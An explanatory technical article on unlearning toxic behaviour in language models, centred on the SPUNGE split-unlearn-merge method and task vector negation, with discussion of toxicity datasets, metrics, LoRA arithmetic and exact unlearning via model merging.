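# Unlearning toxic content in language models by splitting the data and merging the unlearned models

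## Toxic text, unlearning and how both are measured

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a large sample of the web, which contains insults, slurs and stereotypes, so the model learns to produce them too. Researchers call such output toxic. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, define toxicity as anything rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that would make someone want to leave a conversation. Even harmless prompts can lead to toxic output. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, gave harmless sentence openings to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and sampled 25 continuations of each. For 48% of the openings, at least one continuation was toxic.

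One family of remedies is unlearning, which changes a trained model's weights so that the model loses a chosen behaviour or body of knowledge and keeps the rest. In *Split, Unlearn, Merge*, Kadhe, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) proposed to improve existing unlearning methods by sorting the toxic examples by type, unlearning each type in a separate copy of the model, and merging the copies into one.

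### Parameters, fine-tuning and LoRA

A language model consists of numbers called parameters, or weights. Llama 2 7B, a Meta model used in several unlearning experiments, has about seven billion of them. The program that runs the model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and multiplies the vectors by matrices of parameters, layer after layer. The intermediate vectors are the model's activations. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The model's grammar, facts and slurs all depend on the same set of parameters, which aren't labeled by function.

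Developers set a model's parameters in stages. In pretraining, they start from random values and repeatedly adjust them on a huge body of general text to make the actual next token more probable. Fine-tuning continues from there on a smaller, chosen dataset. For a context x and a target text y, it adjusts the parameters to raise the sum of log P(y_t | x, y_<t), the log-probability of each target token given everything before it. This makes the model's output more like the dataset, so fine-tuning on hate speech makes it produce more hateful text.

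Full fine-tuning changes every parameter, so each fine-tuned version is as large as the original. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a cheaper way. Take one weight matrix W with d rows and k columns. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps W fixed and trains two thin matrices: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W, so the layer can use

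W + BA

in place of W. The number r, the rank, is small. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A at rank 16 hold 131,072 between them, less than 1% as many. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model, and a fixed scaling factor sets how strongly BA counts.

LoRA assumes that the change a model needs for a new task is much simpler than the model itself. Hu and colleagues found that this held well enough in practice. On GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, LoRA cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 and matched or beat full fine-tuning in quality. For unlearning, keeping the change BA separate from W matters as much as the reduction in trainable parameters, because an engineer can then add BA to W, remove it or reverse it.

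The same idea applies to a whole model. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, define a task vector as the fine-tuned weights minus the weights before fine-tuning, parameter by parameter:

τ = θ_ft − θ_base

Suppose a model has three parameters, (0.50, −1.20, 0.30), and fine-tuning changes them to (0.58, −1.25, 0.30). The task vector is the difference, (0.08, −0.05, 0). Adding it to the base model gives the fine-tuned model, and adding half of it gives parameters halfway between the two. With LoRA, the task vector's entries are the scaled product BA for each adapted matrix and zero for all other parameters.

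### Forgetting data and forgetting a behaviour

Unlearning starts from a forget set, which holds examples of what the model should lose, here toxic text. Many methods also use a retain set of ordinary examples on which the model should behave as before. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) found in their survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, that how researchers construct these two sets affects the results they report.

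The term "unlearning" first referred to a narrower problem. European data-protection law gives people a right to have their data deleted, and a company may have trained a model on that data already. Here the ideal result is easy to state. If D is the training data and F the forget set, the company wants the model that it would have got by training from scratch on D without F. Retraining a large model costs too much, so researchers look for shortcuts and judge them by how close they come. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, write the condition as

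Dist(unlearned, retrained on D without F) ≤ τ

where Dist is some measure of distance and τ here stands for a tolerance, not a task vector. Training involves chance, so the two sides are distributions over possible models. The distance may concern the weights themselves or the models' behaviour.

A model can meet this condition and still do well on the forget set. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) illustrates this with a dataset of shapes. A model retrained without two of the dataset's many circles still recognises those two, because it learned what a circle is from the rest. That is a success for a privacy request but would be a failure for toxicity, since removing a thousand hateful comments from a corpus that contains millions of them would presumably leave the retrained model about as toxic as the old one.

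Removing a behaviour therefore has to go beyond the examples in the forget set, which are only a sample of that behaviour. Triantafillou and colleagues define the reference for this task as a model trained without any example of the behaviour. Such a model is possible in theory, but nobody can list every toxic passage in a pretraining corpus, and people who work on a large pretrained model seldom control or even know its training data. The forget set may never have been part of that data. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) calls a model pretrained on perfectly filtered data an "oracle" and treats it as a gold standard. Kadhe and colleagues had no such oracle for toxicity and compared their unlearned models with one another and with the base model (the model before unlearning).

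Without a reference, researchers test the model's behaviour instead. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) divides these tests into in-scope tests, such as prompts likely to elicit toxic text, and out-of-scope tests, such as general knowledge questions. Unlearning should change the model's behaviour only on the in-scope tests. The boundary is often hard to draw. For example, a question about the history of a racial slur is benign but close to what the model is supposed to unlearn.

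Researchers disagree over whether removing toxic behaviour from a model should be called "unlearning". Yoon and colleagues would reserve "machine unlearning" for the deletion of specified data and call the rest suppression, editing or alignment, since deciding what counts as harmful is a matter of policy. Triantafillou and colleagues propose nearly the reverse, keeping "unlearning" for behaviours and renaming data deletion "untraining". *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) separates removing the influence of training data from suppressing outputs, and warns that conflating the two creates confusion about what the methods can achieve. A low toxicity score shows only that a model's outputs changed under a certain test, and the model may still differ from one that never saw toxic text.

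### Preference training and filters

Most developers make their models safer by training them on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the second model and uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers to train the language model directly, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

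Both procedures change the weights, as unlearning does, but they differ from it in aim and usually in data. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) describes DPO as shifting the likelihood of outputs, whereas unlearning is supposed to remove the capability itself, so that even someone with full access to the weights cannot elicit it. Researchers disagree about whether current unlearning methods achieve this. Preference training also needs judgements about which of two answers is better, while the simplest unlearning methods need only examples of the unwanted text.

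That can make unlearning cheaper. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, list the drawbacks of RLHF as costly annotation, possible harm to annotators, and the accidental suppression of nuanced language. But the advantage is limited because somebody has to label a forget set too. The distinction between the approaches is also sometimes unclear, since training a model to refuse can be called unlearning, though Yoon and colleagues object to that usage. Kadhe and colleagues present unlearning as a complement to preference training, to be applied before or after it.

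Filters leave the weights unchanged and act while the model generates text. The simplest filter is a list of banned words. When Gehman and colleagues set the probability of every word on such a list to zero, the share of harmless openings with at least one toxic continuation fell only from 48% to 43%. One of the most effective methods they tried uses a toxicity classifier to adjust GPT-2's activations during generation, but it took 14 seconds per continuation instead of 0.2. Anyone with a copy of the weights can also run the model without the filter.

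### Explicit and implicit toxicity

The word list performed poorly because much toxic text contains no banned word. Explicit toxicity consists of slurs, profanity and open abuse. Implicit toxicity conveys contempt or a stereotype in ordinary, even polite, language. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) gives as an example the claim that most members of some group are poor because they do not value education. Some implicit toxicity sounds like praise, such as the claim that a whole people has a natural talent for sport.

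Classifiers often mislabel this kind of text. Hateful comments online often name minority groups, so a classifier can learn to treat a group's name as a sign of hate. It then flags harmless sentences about Muslims and misses politely worded slander.

*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) is a dataset of 274,186 short English statements about 13 groups, among them Black people, Jews, Muslims, Mexicans, women, LGBTQ+ people, and people with physical disabilities. Half of the statements are meant to be toxic and half benign, and 98.2% contain no word from a profanity list. To generate them, the researchers collected 20 to 50 benign example sentences for each group and a further set of toxic ones, prompted GPT-3 with samples of these, and kept the similar sentences it produced. For about 14,000 statements, they also used a toxicity classifier to steer GPT-3 towards text that the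 classifier would misclassify.

A statement's label in the full dataset records the kind of text its prompt was meant to elicit, which GPT-3 did not always produce. In a check on 125 prompts, human raters agreed with the label for 95.2% of the ordinary statements from benign prompts, but for only 67.7% of those from toxic prompts. Human ratings are therefore more trustworthy. Three people scored each statement in a 792-statement test set from 1 (clearly benign) to 5 (very offensive), and Hartvigsen and colleagues counted scores above 3 as toxic and a score of exactly 3 as ambiguous. All three raters agreed on the class for 55% of the statements, and at least two agreed for 93%. Kadhe and colleagues drew their forget sets from a human-rated training portion of 8,960 statements.

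RealToxicityPrompts, the dataset behind the GPT-2 figures above, consists of about 100,000 sentence openings from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Gehman and colleagues scored whole sentences with Perspective API, a commercial classifier that estimates the probability that a reader would find a text toxic. They took 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale, cut each sentence in half, and scored the halves separately. About 22,000 of the openings are toxic by themselves, with a score of at least 0.5. The rest are useful for testing whether a model produces toxic text even when the prompt isn't toxic.

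Civil Comments is the only one of the three whose text was both written and rated by people. It contains 1.8 million comments posted on English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017. Raters labeled each comment "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" or "not toxic", and about 8% of the comments count as toxic. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) explains that the published score is the share of raters who found the comment toxic, so a score of 0.8 can mean eight raters out of ten. Borkan and colleagues released the set to test classifiers for bias, and had raters mark which identities are mentioned in 450,000 of the comments. Unlearning researchers also use it as a source of toxic text for forget sets.

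Kadhe and colleagues use ToxiGen to represent implicit toxicity and the other two datasets to represent explicit toxicity. Those two fit the explicit label only loosely, because neither selects for slurs or profanity, and a comment can be rude enough to drive people away without containing a swearword.

### Three measures

The toxicity rate is the share of a model's completions that a classifier labels toxic. Kadhe and colleagues prompt the model with ToxiGen test statements, have it continue each one by always choosing the most probable next token, and pass the completions to a classifier fine-tuned on ToxiGen. The rate reflects any classifier errors and also depends on the prompts. Before any unlearning, Llama 2 7B had a rate of 15.95% on ToxiGen and 6.40% on RealToxicityPrompts.

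Different papers may define toxicity rates differently. Gehman and colleagues report how often at least one of 25 samples is toxic, which gives a much higher figure than the share of individual samples that are toxic. If each sample independently had a 3% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one in 25 would be 1 − 0.97^25, or about 53%.

Reductions in toxicity can also be confusing because they can be stated in percentage points or relative to the original rate. If a model writes 100 toxic completions out of 1,000 before unlearning and 70 afterwards, the rate falls from 10% to 7%. That is a drop of 3 percentage points and a relative drop of 30%, and both figures are correct. A fall from 1% to 0.7% is also a 30% reduction, but it removes only 3 toxic completions per 1,000 instead of 30. Kadhe and colleagues state their headline improvements in the relative form.

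A low toxicity rate is worth little if the model has stopped making sense. Ilharco and colleagues produced an extreme case when they trained GPT-2 Large to make toxic text less probable, by running fine-tuning in reverse. The share of toxic output fell to 0.0%, and the model was ruined. What exposed the damage was its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens,

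perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log P(token | preceding tokens) )

If the model gives every token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. GPT-2 Large's perplexity on a fixed sample of Wikipedia articles rose from 16.4 to more than ten billion.

Kadhe and colleagues instead compute the perplexity of the unlearned model's output under a larger, independent model, Llama 2 13B. A low value means that the larger model assigns the text a high probability, which serves as a rough proxy for fluency. However, a model that keeps repeating the same phrase can also score well, and the measure doesn't account for whether a sentence is true or answers the prompt.

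Finally, Kadhe and colleagues measure general ability by averaging a model's accuracy over ten standard benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics word problems), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a text) and TruthfulQA (questions that people often answer with common misconceptions). A steady average suggests that the model has kept its general ability, but it can hide a loss on one benchmark. If accuracy falls by 10 points on the mathematics test and rises by 1 point on each of the other nine, the average falls by only 0.1 points.

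### Split, unlearn, merge

Kadhe and four co-authors at IBM Research released SPUNGE in June 2024 and also presented it as a poster at a workshop of that year's ICML, a machine-learning conference. SPUNGE splits a forget set by attribute, a label attached to each example, such as the group that the text attacks. Texts against women go in one subset, texts against Muslims in another, and so on. An existing unlearning method then runs separately on each subset, always starting from the same base model, so five subsets give five models that have each unlearned one kind of toxicity. The merge subtracts the base model from each of the five, combines the resulting task vectors into one, and adds that to the base model, which produces a single model of the original size. The same parameter may have changed in opposite directions in two of the five models. SPUNGE handles these sign conflicts with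 TIES, a merging procedure that picks one direction for each parameter and averages only the changes that agree with it.

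## Splitting the harmful data by type

SPUNGE leaves the user to supply two functions. The function attr(x) takes a text x and returns its type, for example "women" if the text attacks women. The function proc(x) prepares the text for unlearning. In the algorithm of Kadhe and colleagues, each type a_t then goes through three steps:

D_t = { x in D : attr(x) = a_t }

D_t′ = { proc(x) : x in D_t }

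θ_t = U(θ_base, D_t′)

Here D is the whole forget set and U is any unlearning method. In practice, proc discards texts that aren't toxic enough, and it can add ordinary examples when U needs a retain set.

Every run starts from θ_base, so an engineer can do the runs in any order or all at once, and the task vectors all measure change from the same point, as the merge requires. If a single model unlearns the types one after another, damage to its other abilities can accumulate. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Merging Approach for Continual MLLM Unlearning*, compared the two methods across 100 deletion requests on Qwen2-VL-7B, an image-and-text model. Applying the requests in sequence reduced accuracy on image questions that the model should still answer from 88.1% to 45.5%. Accuracy fell only to 75.6% when they trained a separate set of LoRA matrices, called an adapter, for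 each request from the same base model and then merged the adapters. Accuracy on the material to be forgotten was similar, at 25.3% for the sequential method and 28.7% for merging. The requests concerned specific pieces of information, not toxicity, and the merge was more elaborate than TIES.

### Where the labels come from

Kadhe and colleagues suggest getting attr from annotations that come with the data or from a classifier. Annotations are easier to use. Each ToxiGen statement comes from a prompt about one group, so its target is already known. A classifier extends the method to unlabeled text but makes errors. One that relies on group names, for instance, would presumably misclassify a statement that slanders a group without naming it.

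A third option is to cluster the texts by similarity. This requires no labels, but the clusters may follow topic or writing style instead of the kind of harm. They also depend on the whole dataset, so adding or removing a few texts can move others from one cluster to another.

A text can also fit two types. An insult aimed at Muslim women belongs with both the texts against Muslims and the texts against women, but attr returns only one value, so the algorithm as written puts the insult in one subset. A user could copy the text into both subsets, which gives it double weight, or create a separate subset for each combination, which soon produces many tiny subsets.

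ToxiGen largely avoids the problem because of how its makers built it, but datasets of ordinary comments don't. *DAPI* (Cho, Kim and Ko, 2025) uses a set of Wikipedia discussion comments, of which 15,294 are toxic. Of these, 5,707 fit none of the labels "obscene", "insult", "identity attack" and "threat". Annotators applied those four labels 18,209 times in total, so many of the other 9,587 toxic comments must carry two or more.

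### The three splits

In their main experiment, Kadhe and colleagues split ToxiGen by targeted group. They chose five of its 13 groups to represent different kinds of identity: Mexicans, women, Muslims, LGBTQ people, and people with physical disabilities. If the 8,960 human-rated training statements are evenly spread, each group has about 690. They keep the statements rated 3 or higher for toxicity, so the forget sets include some from the ambiguous middle of the scale.

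The five subsets contain no text about the other eight groups, which include Black people and Jews, but the ToxiGen test prompts cover all 13. The overall toxicity rate therefore depends partly on whether unlearning toxicity toward five groups also reduces it toward the rest. Kadhe and colleagues report results by group only for the five. In *UniDetox* (2025), Lu, Isonuma and colleagues designed their test of another detoxification method to separate domains that the toxic training text covered from those it left out. The training text covered gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, and they tested on those domains as well as on physical and mental disability.

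A further experiment separates implicit from explicit toxicity. For the implicit subset, Kadhe and colleagues took ToxiGen statements with the highest human rating, 5. For the explicit subset, they took Civil Comments with a severe toxicity score above 0.35, meaning that more than about a third of the raters called the comment "very toxic". Here attr(x) is effectively the dataset a text came from. The subsets differ in authorship as well as in how openly they insult people, since GPT-3 wrote the ToxiGen statements and newspaper readers wrote the comments. An advantage from this split could come from any of these differences.

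Kadhe and colleagues also applied SPUNGE to hazardous knowledge, with one subset on biology and one on cybersecurity. The biology texts are research papers related to the questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge useful for building weapons or attacking computers. The cybersecurity texts are passages from the code-sharing site GitHub, found by keyword search. The joint run used for comparison alternates between one batch of biology texts and one batch of cybersecurity texts.

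### Why splitting could help

Unlearning each type separately reduced toxicity more than unlearning them together, but Kadhe and colleagues did not test why. At least three explanations are possible, and they lead to different predictions.

**Large types dominate a joint run.** Training follows the gradient, the list of numbers that tells how to change each parameter to improve the model's score on the training objective. In a joint run the gradient is an average over examples, so on average each type counts in proportion to its size:

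g = Σ_t (n_t / n) · g_t

where n_t is the number of texts of type t, n is the total and g_t is the average gradient for that type. Cho and colleagues' comments include 8,449 obscene ones and 478 threats. A joint run on them would give obscenity almost 18 times the weight of threats, and training might end before the model had unlearned to threaten.

If this is the reason, splitting should help the small types most and bring little benefit when the types are equal in size. Sampling small types more often in a joint run could then give the same result.

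Cho and colleagues found some support for the idea in GPT-2 Large. They trained classifiers on the model's activations to find a direction associated with toxicity, then subtracted that direction while the model generated text, leaving the weights unchanged. On 1,199 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, a single direction for all toxicity reduced the average toxicity score from 0.42 to 0.22. Five directions, one for each type and one for the remainder, reduced it to 0.09. Splitting helped with both small and large types, though the explanation predicts a benefit only for small ones. The five-direction version also adjusted the strength of the subtraction at every token, which accounts for part of the improvement.

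At each token, Cho and colleagues' method selects the one direction that best fits the current text, which they found worked better than using all the directions together. SPUNGE lacks this advantage because it has to combine its task vectors once, before the model receives a prompt.

Differences in subset size can't explain all of SPUNGE's results. The joint run on biology and cybersecurity already used equal numbers of batches from each subject, and splitting still brought a modest improvement.

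**Different types of harmful text pull the weights in opposing directions.** Suppose a model has two parameters, and texts attacking one group produce the gradient (1, 2) while texts attacking another produce (1, −2). The average is (1, 0), so unlearning both types together changes only the first parameter, although each type also requires a change to the second. Researchers measure this conflict by cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0 for gradients at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In this example it is −0.6.

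If this explanation is right, the similarities between types should be negative. Each separate model should unlearn its own type well, but much of the benefit should disappear in the merge, because the second parameter has risen in one model and fallen in the other. Splitting would postpone this conflict until the merge, where TIES has to resolve it.

Recent measurements give this explanation little support. In *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Meta's Llama 3 8B to compute gradients for pairs of texts about the same person. Fewer than 10% of the pairs conflicted when the passages were truthful, but nearly half did when the passages were invented and contradicted one another, for example by giving the novelist Stephen King two different birthplaces. These gradients are for learning the texts, but unlearning by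 reversed training flips the sign of both gradients in a pair, so their similarity doesn't change. Conflict thus seems to arise when texts require a model to do incompatible things. It isn't obvious that insults to different groups do so, since a model can stop producing all of them at once.

Finished task vectors provide similar evidence. Zhong, Yang and Zhu (2025), in *Hierarchical Federated Unlearning for Large Language Models*, unlearned biology and cybersecurity separately in Zephyr-7B, a chat model that Kadhe and colleagues also used. Vectors from different parts of the same subject pointed in similar directions, while vectors from different subjects were nearly at right angles, so a small step along one subject's vector should have little effect on the other subject. For types of toxicity, the closest measurement is again from Cho and colleagues, whose directions all had positive similarities,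 from 0.15 to 0.76, with insults and obscenity the most similar. This suggests that types of toxicity overlap more than they conflict, though these directions are in the activations and the result may not carry over to weights.

The clearer conflict is between forgetting and retaining. *AIM* (2026) reports gradient measurements from the image-processing part of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model for images and text. Gradients from different examples in the forget set agreed strongly in every layer, while the similarity between forget and retain gradients averaged about −0.12. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) also reports negative similarities between forget and retain gradients for every method tested. Splitting the forget set by type does not address this conflict, because each run must still both forget and retain.

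**Each run can have its own settings.** A joint run has one learning rate (which sets the size of each training step) and one stopping point. If one type is easy to unlearn and another is hard, the joint run must either go too far on the easy type or stop too early on the hard one. Separate runs can each stop at the right point for their type. Separate settings could help even when the types are equal in size and their gradients point in similar directions. The benefit should shrink if all runs use the same settings, and a better-tuned joint run should recover some of it.

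Kadhe and colleagues changed the settings when they split the data, because the subsets were smaller. For task vector negation on Zephyr, they raised the learning rate from 0.00002 in the joint run to 0.0001 in the separate runs. For RMU, they made two passes over the data in the separate runs and stopped early if the activations had moved far enough from those of the base model. Some of the measured advantage may come from these changes. They can't account for all of it, because splitting also helped on Llama 2 7B, for which the paper reports a single learning rate.

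The best evidence that the choice of subsets matters comes from image classifiers. In *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) divided 3,000 images into three subsets by how far the model had memorised them, meaning how much its success on an image depended on having trained on it. They scored each result from 0 to 1 by how closely the unlearned model's accuracy matched that of a model retrained without the images. One method scored 0.849 when it unlearned all the images together, 0.937 when it unlearned the three subsets in turn, and 0.712 when it unlearned three random subsets instead. Across four methods and two datasets, unlearning random subsets never scored higher than unlearning all the images together. Choosing a different method for each memorisation-based subset raised the score to 0.965.

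Smaller runs are therefore not better just because they are smaller. The texts in each subset need to have something relevant in common. The comparison is indirect, because Zhao and colleagues unlearned the subsets one after another and did not merge any models. Kadhe and colleagues did not test a random split of their toxic texts.

### Costs and flexibility

Splitting does not add much computation. Five runs, each over a fifth of the data, process as many texts in total as one run over all of it, and they can run in parallel. The extra work consists of loading the model five times, checking five results and, for RMU, making a second pass over the data. Small subsets also make individual runs less reliable. Zhong and colleagues divided their biology texts at random into three parts and used the same method on each. Accuracy on hazardous biology questions fell from 64% to about 33% in two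 of the runs but did not fall in the third. Merging the three without testing them first would have included the failed run.

Storage is modest if each run produces a LoRA adapter. For Llama 2 7B, Kadhe and colleagues used rank 64 on six matrices in each of the model's 32 layers. Each adapter has about 143 million parameters, or 2% of the model, so five adapters take up about a tenth as much space as the model.

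An engineer who keeps the adapters can change the forget set later. Adding a sixth type only requires training one more adapter from the base model and repeating the merge. This idea predates SPUNGE. *Unlearn What You Want to Forget* (2023) describes small unlearning layers, trained separately for successive deletion requests, and a formula that fuses them into one without further training. *CATA* (2026) stores a task vector for every request, computed relative to the original model, and recombines all of them when a new request arrives.

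In principle an engineer could withdraw a type in the same way. If unlearning the texts about LGBTQ people had made the model avoid the subject altogether, a new merge could leave that adapter out. Wang and colleagues tested how well this works with 20 adapters for images and text. They left out one adapter at a time, merged the other 19, and tested the model on the material the missing adapter should have removed. With a direct merge, accuracy often recovered only a little, because the remaining adapters also suppressed that material. It recovered more clearly after they adjusted the adapters to reduce interference. Overlapping types of toxicity would probably show the same effect, so leaving out the adapter for one type would not restore the base model's behaviour on that type.

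### Exact deletion by leaving out a shard

Training on separate parts of a dataset also allows a different kind of unlearning, with a much stronger guarantee. In sharded training, a developer divides the training data into parts called shards, trains a model on each and combines the models' outputs. To delete one person's data, the developer removes it and retrains only the model whose shard contained it. The result is exactly the same as if the developer had never trained on that data.

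Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, do the same with merged weights. They fine-tune a pretrained model separately on each user's data and add up the task vectors:

θ_merged = θ_base + τ_1 + τ_2 + … + τ_T

Deleting user 2 means subtracting τ_2, which leaves the same sum as if user 2 had never taken part. The developer doesn't need to store the individual vectors, because retraining on user 2's data with the same random numbers, software and hardware reproduces τ_2. If 500 users leave one by one, recomputing their vectors takes 499 small training runs, while retraining on everyone who remains after each departure would take the equivalent of about 125,000.

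Simple merging works badly at this scale. Merging 200 models reduced performance on one dataset to that of the model before fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues' method, SIFT-Masks, assigns every parameter a random sign, plus or minus, before training. During fine-tuning, it resets to zero any change with the opposite sign. It records which parameters changed for each user and applies only those entries of the merged vector when serving that user. On the dataset where simple merging failed, SIFT-Masks restored the probability of the correct answers to 99%.

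The signs have to be random because choosing them based on the data would break the guarantee. TIES determines each sign from all the models, so removing one model can change the sign and therefore what the other models contribute. When this happens, subtracting the removed model gives the wrong result, and the developer has to merge the remaining models again, retraining any that weren't saved. Shards formed by clustering have a similar problem, since deleting one user's data can change the clusters.

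Keeping every adapter would still not give SPUNGE an exact unlearning guarantee. The guarantee works because a user's data entered the model through one known term of the sum, and θ_base was never trained on it. Toxicity learned in pretraining is already in θ_base, mixed with everything else the model learned, so there is no separate term to remove. Kuo and colleagues say that this kind of exact unlearning can't be applied to models trained in another way, such as pretrained ones, or to data that is no longer available.

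Removing a vector in SIFT-Masks makes the model forget something it learned, whereas removing one in SPUNGE brings back some of the toxicity, because each SPUNGE vector holds an attempt to unlearn something. To delete toxicity exactly, a developer would have to keep each type of toxic text out of pretraining and add it later in a separate shard, and it would be simpler not to add the text at all.

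## Unlearning a subset by subtracting a task vector

After the split, SPUNGE uses an unlearning method U to produce an unlearned model from each subset. Kadhe and colleagues tried RMU, which works on the model's activations, and task vector negation (TVN), an older and simpler method that works directly on the weights. TVN begins by making a copy of the model more toxic.

### Fine-tune, take the difference, subtract

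Suppose a subset contains texts that attack women. An engineer fine-tunes a copy of the base model on them, which makes the copy more hostile to women, and computes its task vector τ. The engineer then moves the base model in the opposite direction:

θ_new = θ_base − λτ

The number λ sets how much of the task vector is subtracted. For the three-parameter model from earlier, with weights (0.50, −1.20, 0.30) and task vector (0.08, −0.05, 0), λ = 1 gives new weights of (0.42, −1.15, 0.30) and λ = 0.5 gives (0.46, −1.175, 0.30). The toxic model, the base model and the new model lie on a straight line, with the base model between the other two. TVN relies on the assumption that if moving one way along this line adds toxicity, moving the other way removes it. This isn't guaranteed, because a model's output is not a linear function of its weights, but it tends to hold for small changes.

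Gradient ascent, the reversed fine-tuning that ruined GPT-2 Large, looks more direct than subtracting a task vector because it doesn't need a copy of the model fine-tuned on toxic text. With a single plain gradient step, the two methods would give the same result at λ = 1, since reversing a step towards the text is the same as stepping away from it. Over many steps their results differ because, after the first step, they compute gradients at different weights.

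Gradient ascent makes those models steadily worse. Ordinary fine-tuning levels off because a token's probability can't exceed 1, and the gradient shrinks as the probability gets close. In gradient ascent, the log-probability of a text can fall without limit, and the gradient doesn't fade as the probability approaches zero. Training therefore keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped producing the text, and it can make toxic English less probable by making all English less probable.

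TVN computes gradients only while fine-tuning the model on toxic text, and the fine-tuned model still writes fluent, though hateful, English. Subtracting the task vector moves the weights in a fixed direction, so the engineer can try several values of λ without further training. A larger λ removes more toxicity but also does more damage to the model's other abilities.

### The first test on toxicity

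Ilharco and colleagues introduced TVN in 2022 and tested it on three sizes of GPT-2. They fine-tuned each model for five passes over Civil Comments with a toxicity score above 0.8. They tried eleven values of λ between 0 and 1 and kept the largest one that left the perplexity on Wikipedia articles within 0.5 points of the base model's. From each model they then sampled 1,000 texts, all beginning with "I don't care if this is controversial" to encourage toxic output, and labeled them with an open-source classifier called Detoxify. GPT-2 Large gave these results:

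| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | above 10^10 |
| Random vector applied | 4.8% | 16.4 |

The random vector was as large as the task vector in every layer but changed nothing, so reducing toxicity depends on the direction of the change and not merely on disturbing the weights. The perplexity of 16.9 is exactly the maximum that the rule for choosing λ allowed. It therefore reflects how much damage the researchers were willing to accept, and the 0.8% is the result they achieved within that limit.

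That 0.8% is 8 toxic texts out of 1,000, down from 48. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments reduced the number to 18. Chance could explain part of a difference as small as ten texts, so the evidence that TVN beats this simpler method is weaker than the evidence that it reduces toxicity.

The comparison with gradient ascent is also less one-sided than it looks, because Ilharco and colleagues tuned λ for TVN but applied gradient ascent at full strength. When they tested image classifiers partway between the base model and the gradient-ascent model, these kept much more general accuracy than the gradient-ascent model and offered even better trade-offs than TVN. TVN may therefore do less damage largely because its λ can be tuned.

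TVN reduced toxic output less in the smaller models, from 4.3% to 1.8% in GPT-2 Medium and from 3.7% to 2.5% in GPT-2 Small. Ilharco and colleagues conclude that the method works better on larger models. But perplexity rose by only 0.1 in GPT-2 Small, which suggests that the search had reached its upper limit of λ = 1 and that a stronger subtraction might have removed more toxic output. On the hardest prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, all three models still produced a good deal of toxic text.

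The experiments on images revealed another limit. The less fine-tuning improved a model at a task, the less its performance on that task fell when the researchers subtracted the task vector. If a model already shows a behaviour strongly, fine-tuning changes it little, and the resulting vector has no clear direction. The method suited GPT-2 Large because fine-tuning raised its toxic output from 4.8% to 57%. For a model that is already very toxic, Ilharco and colleagues suggest using a scaled-down gradient-ascent vector instead.

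They also found that a task vector's direction in image models settled early in training, and that vectors taken after a few hundred steps combined about as well as the final ones, so short runs on small subsets may be enough for SPUNGE. But image models built from combined vectors lost accuracy faster than the individual models did as the learning rate rose. That is a risk for SPUNGE, since Kadhe and colleagues raised the learning rate for their separate Zephyr runs.

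### Negating a LoRA adapter

With LoRA, the task vector for a weight matrix W is the product BA, so subtraction gives W − λBA. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations*, pointed out a trap here. An engineer who reverses the sign of every number in the adapter changes nothing, because

(−B)(−A) = BA

Negating both A and B would leave their product unchanged because the two minus signs cancel, so only one matrix may change sign. Zhang and colleagues negate B, though negating A instead would work equally well. Likewise, only one matrix may be multiplied by λ, since multiplying both would scale their product by λ².

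The general rule is to change an adapter's parameters in whatever way reverses its effect on the activations. (IA)³, another parameter-efficient fine-tuning method, multiplies activations by trained factors that start at 1. The opposite of a factor l is therefore 2 − l, which turns an increase of 20% (1.2) into a decrease of 20% (0.8). Reversing the factor's sign instead would change the activations drastically.

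Adding adapters needs similar care, because adding the matrices of two adapters separately gives (B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂), which contains the unwanted terms B₁A₂ and B₂A₁ as well as the intended changes B₁A₁ and B₂A₂. Computing B₁A₁ and B₂A₂ before adding them avoids the unwanted terms but requires handling full-size matrices. Zhang and colleagues add the matrices separately and start every adapter from the same A, hoping this makes the adapters easier to combine.

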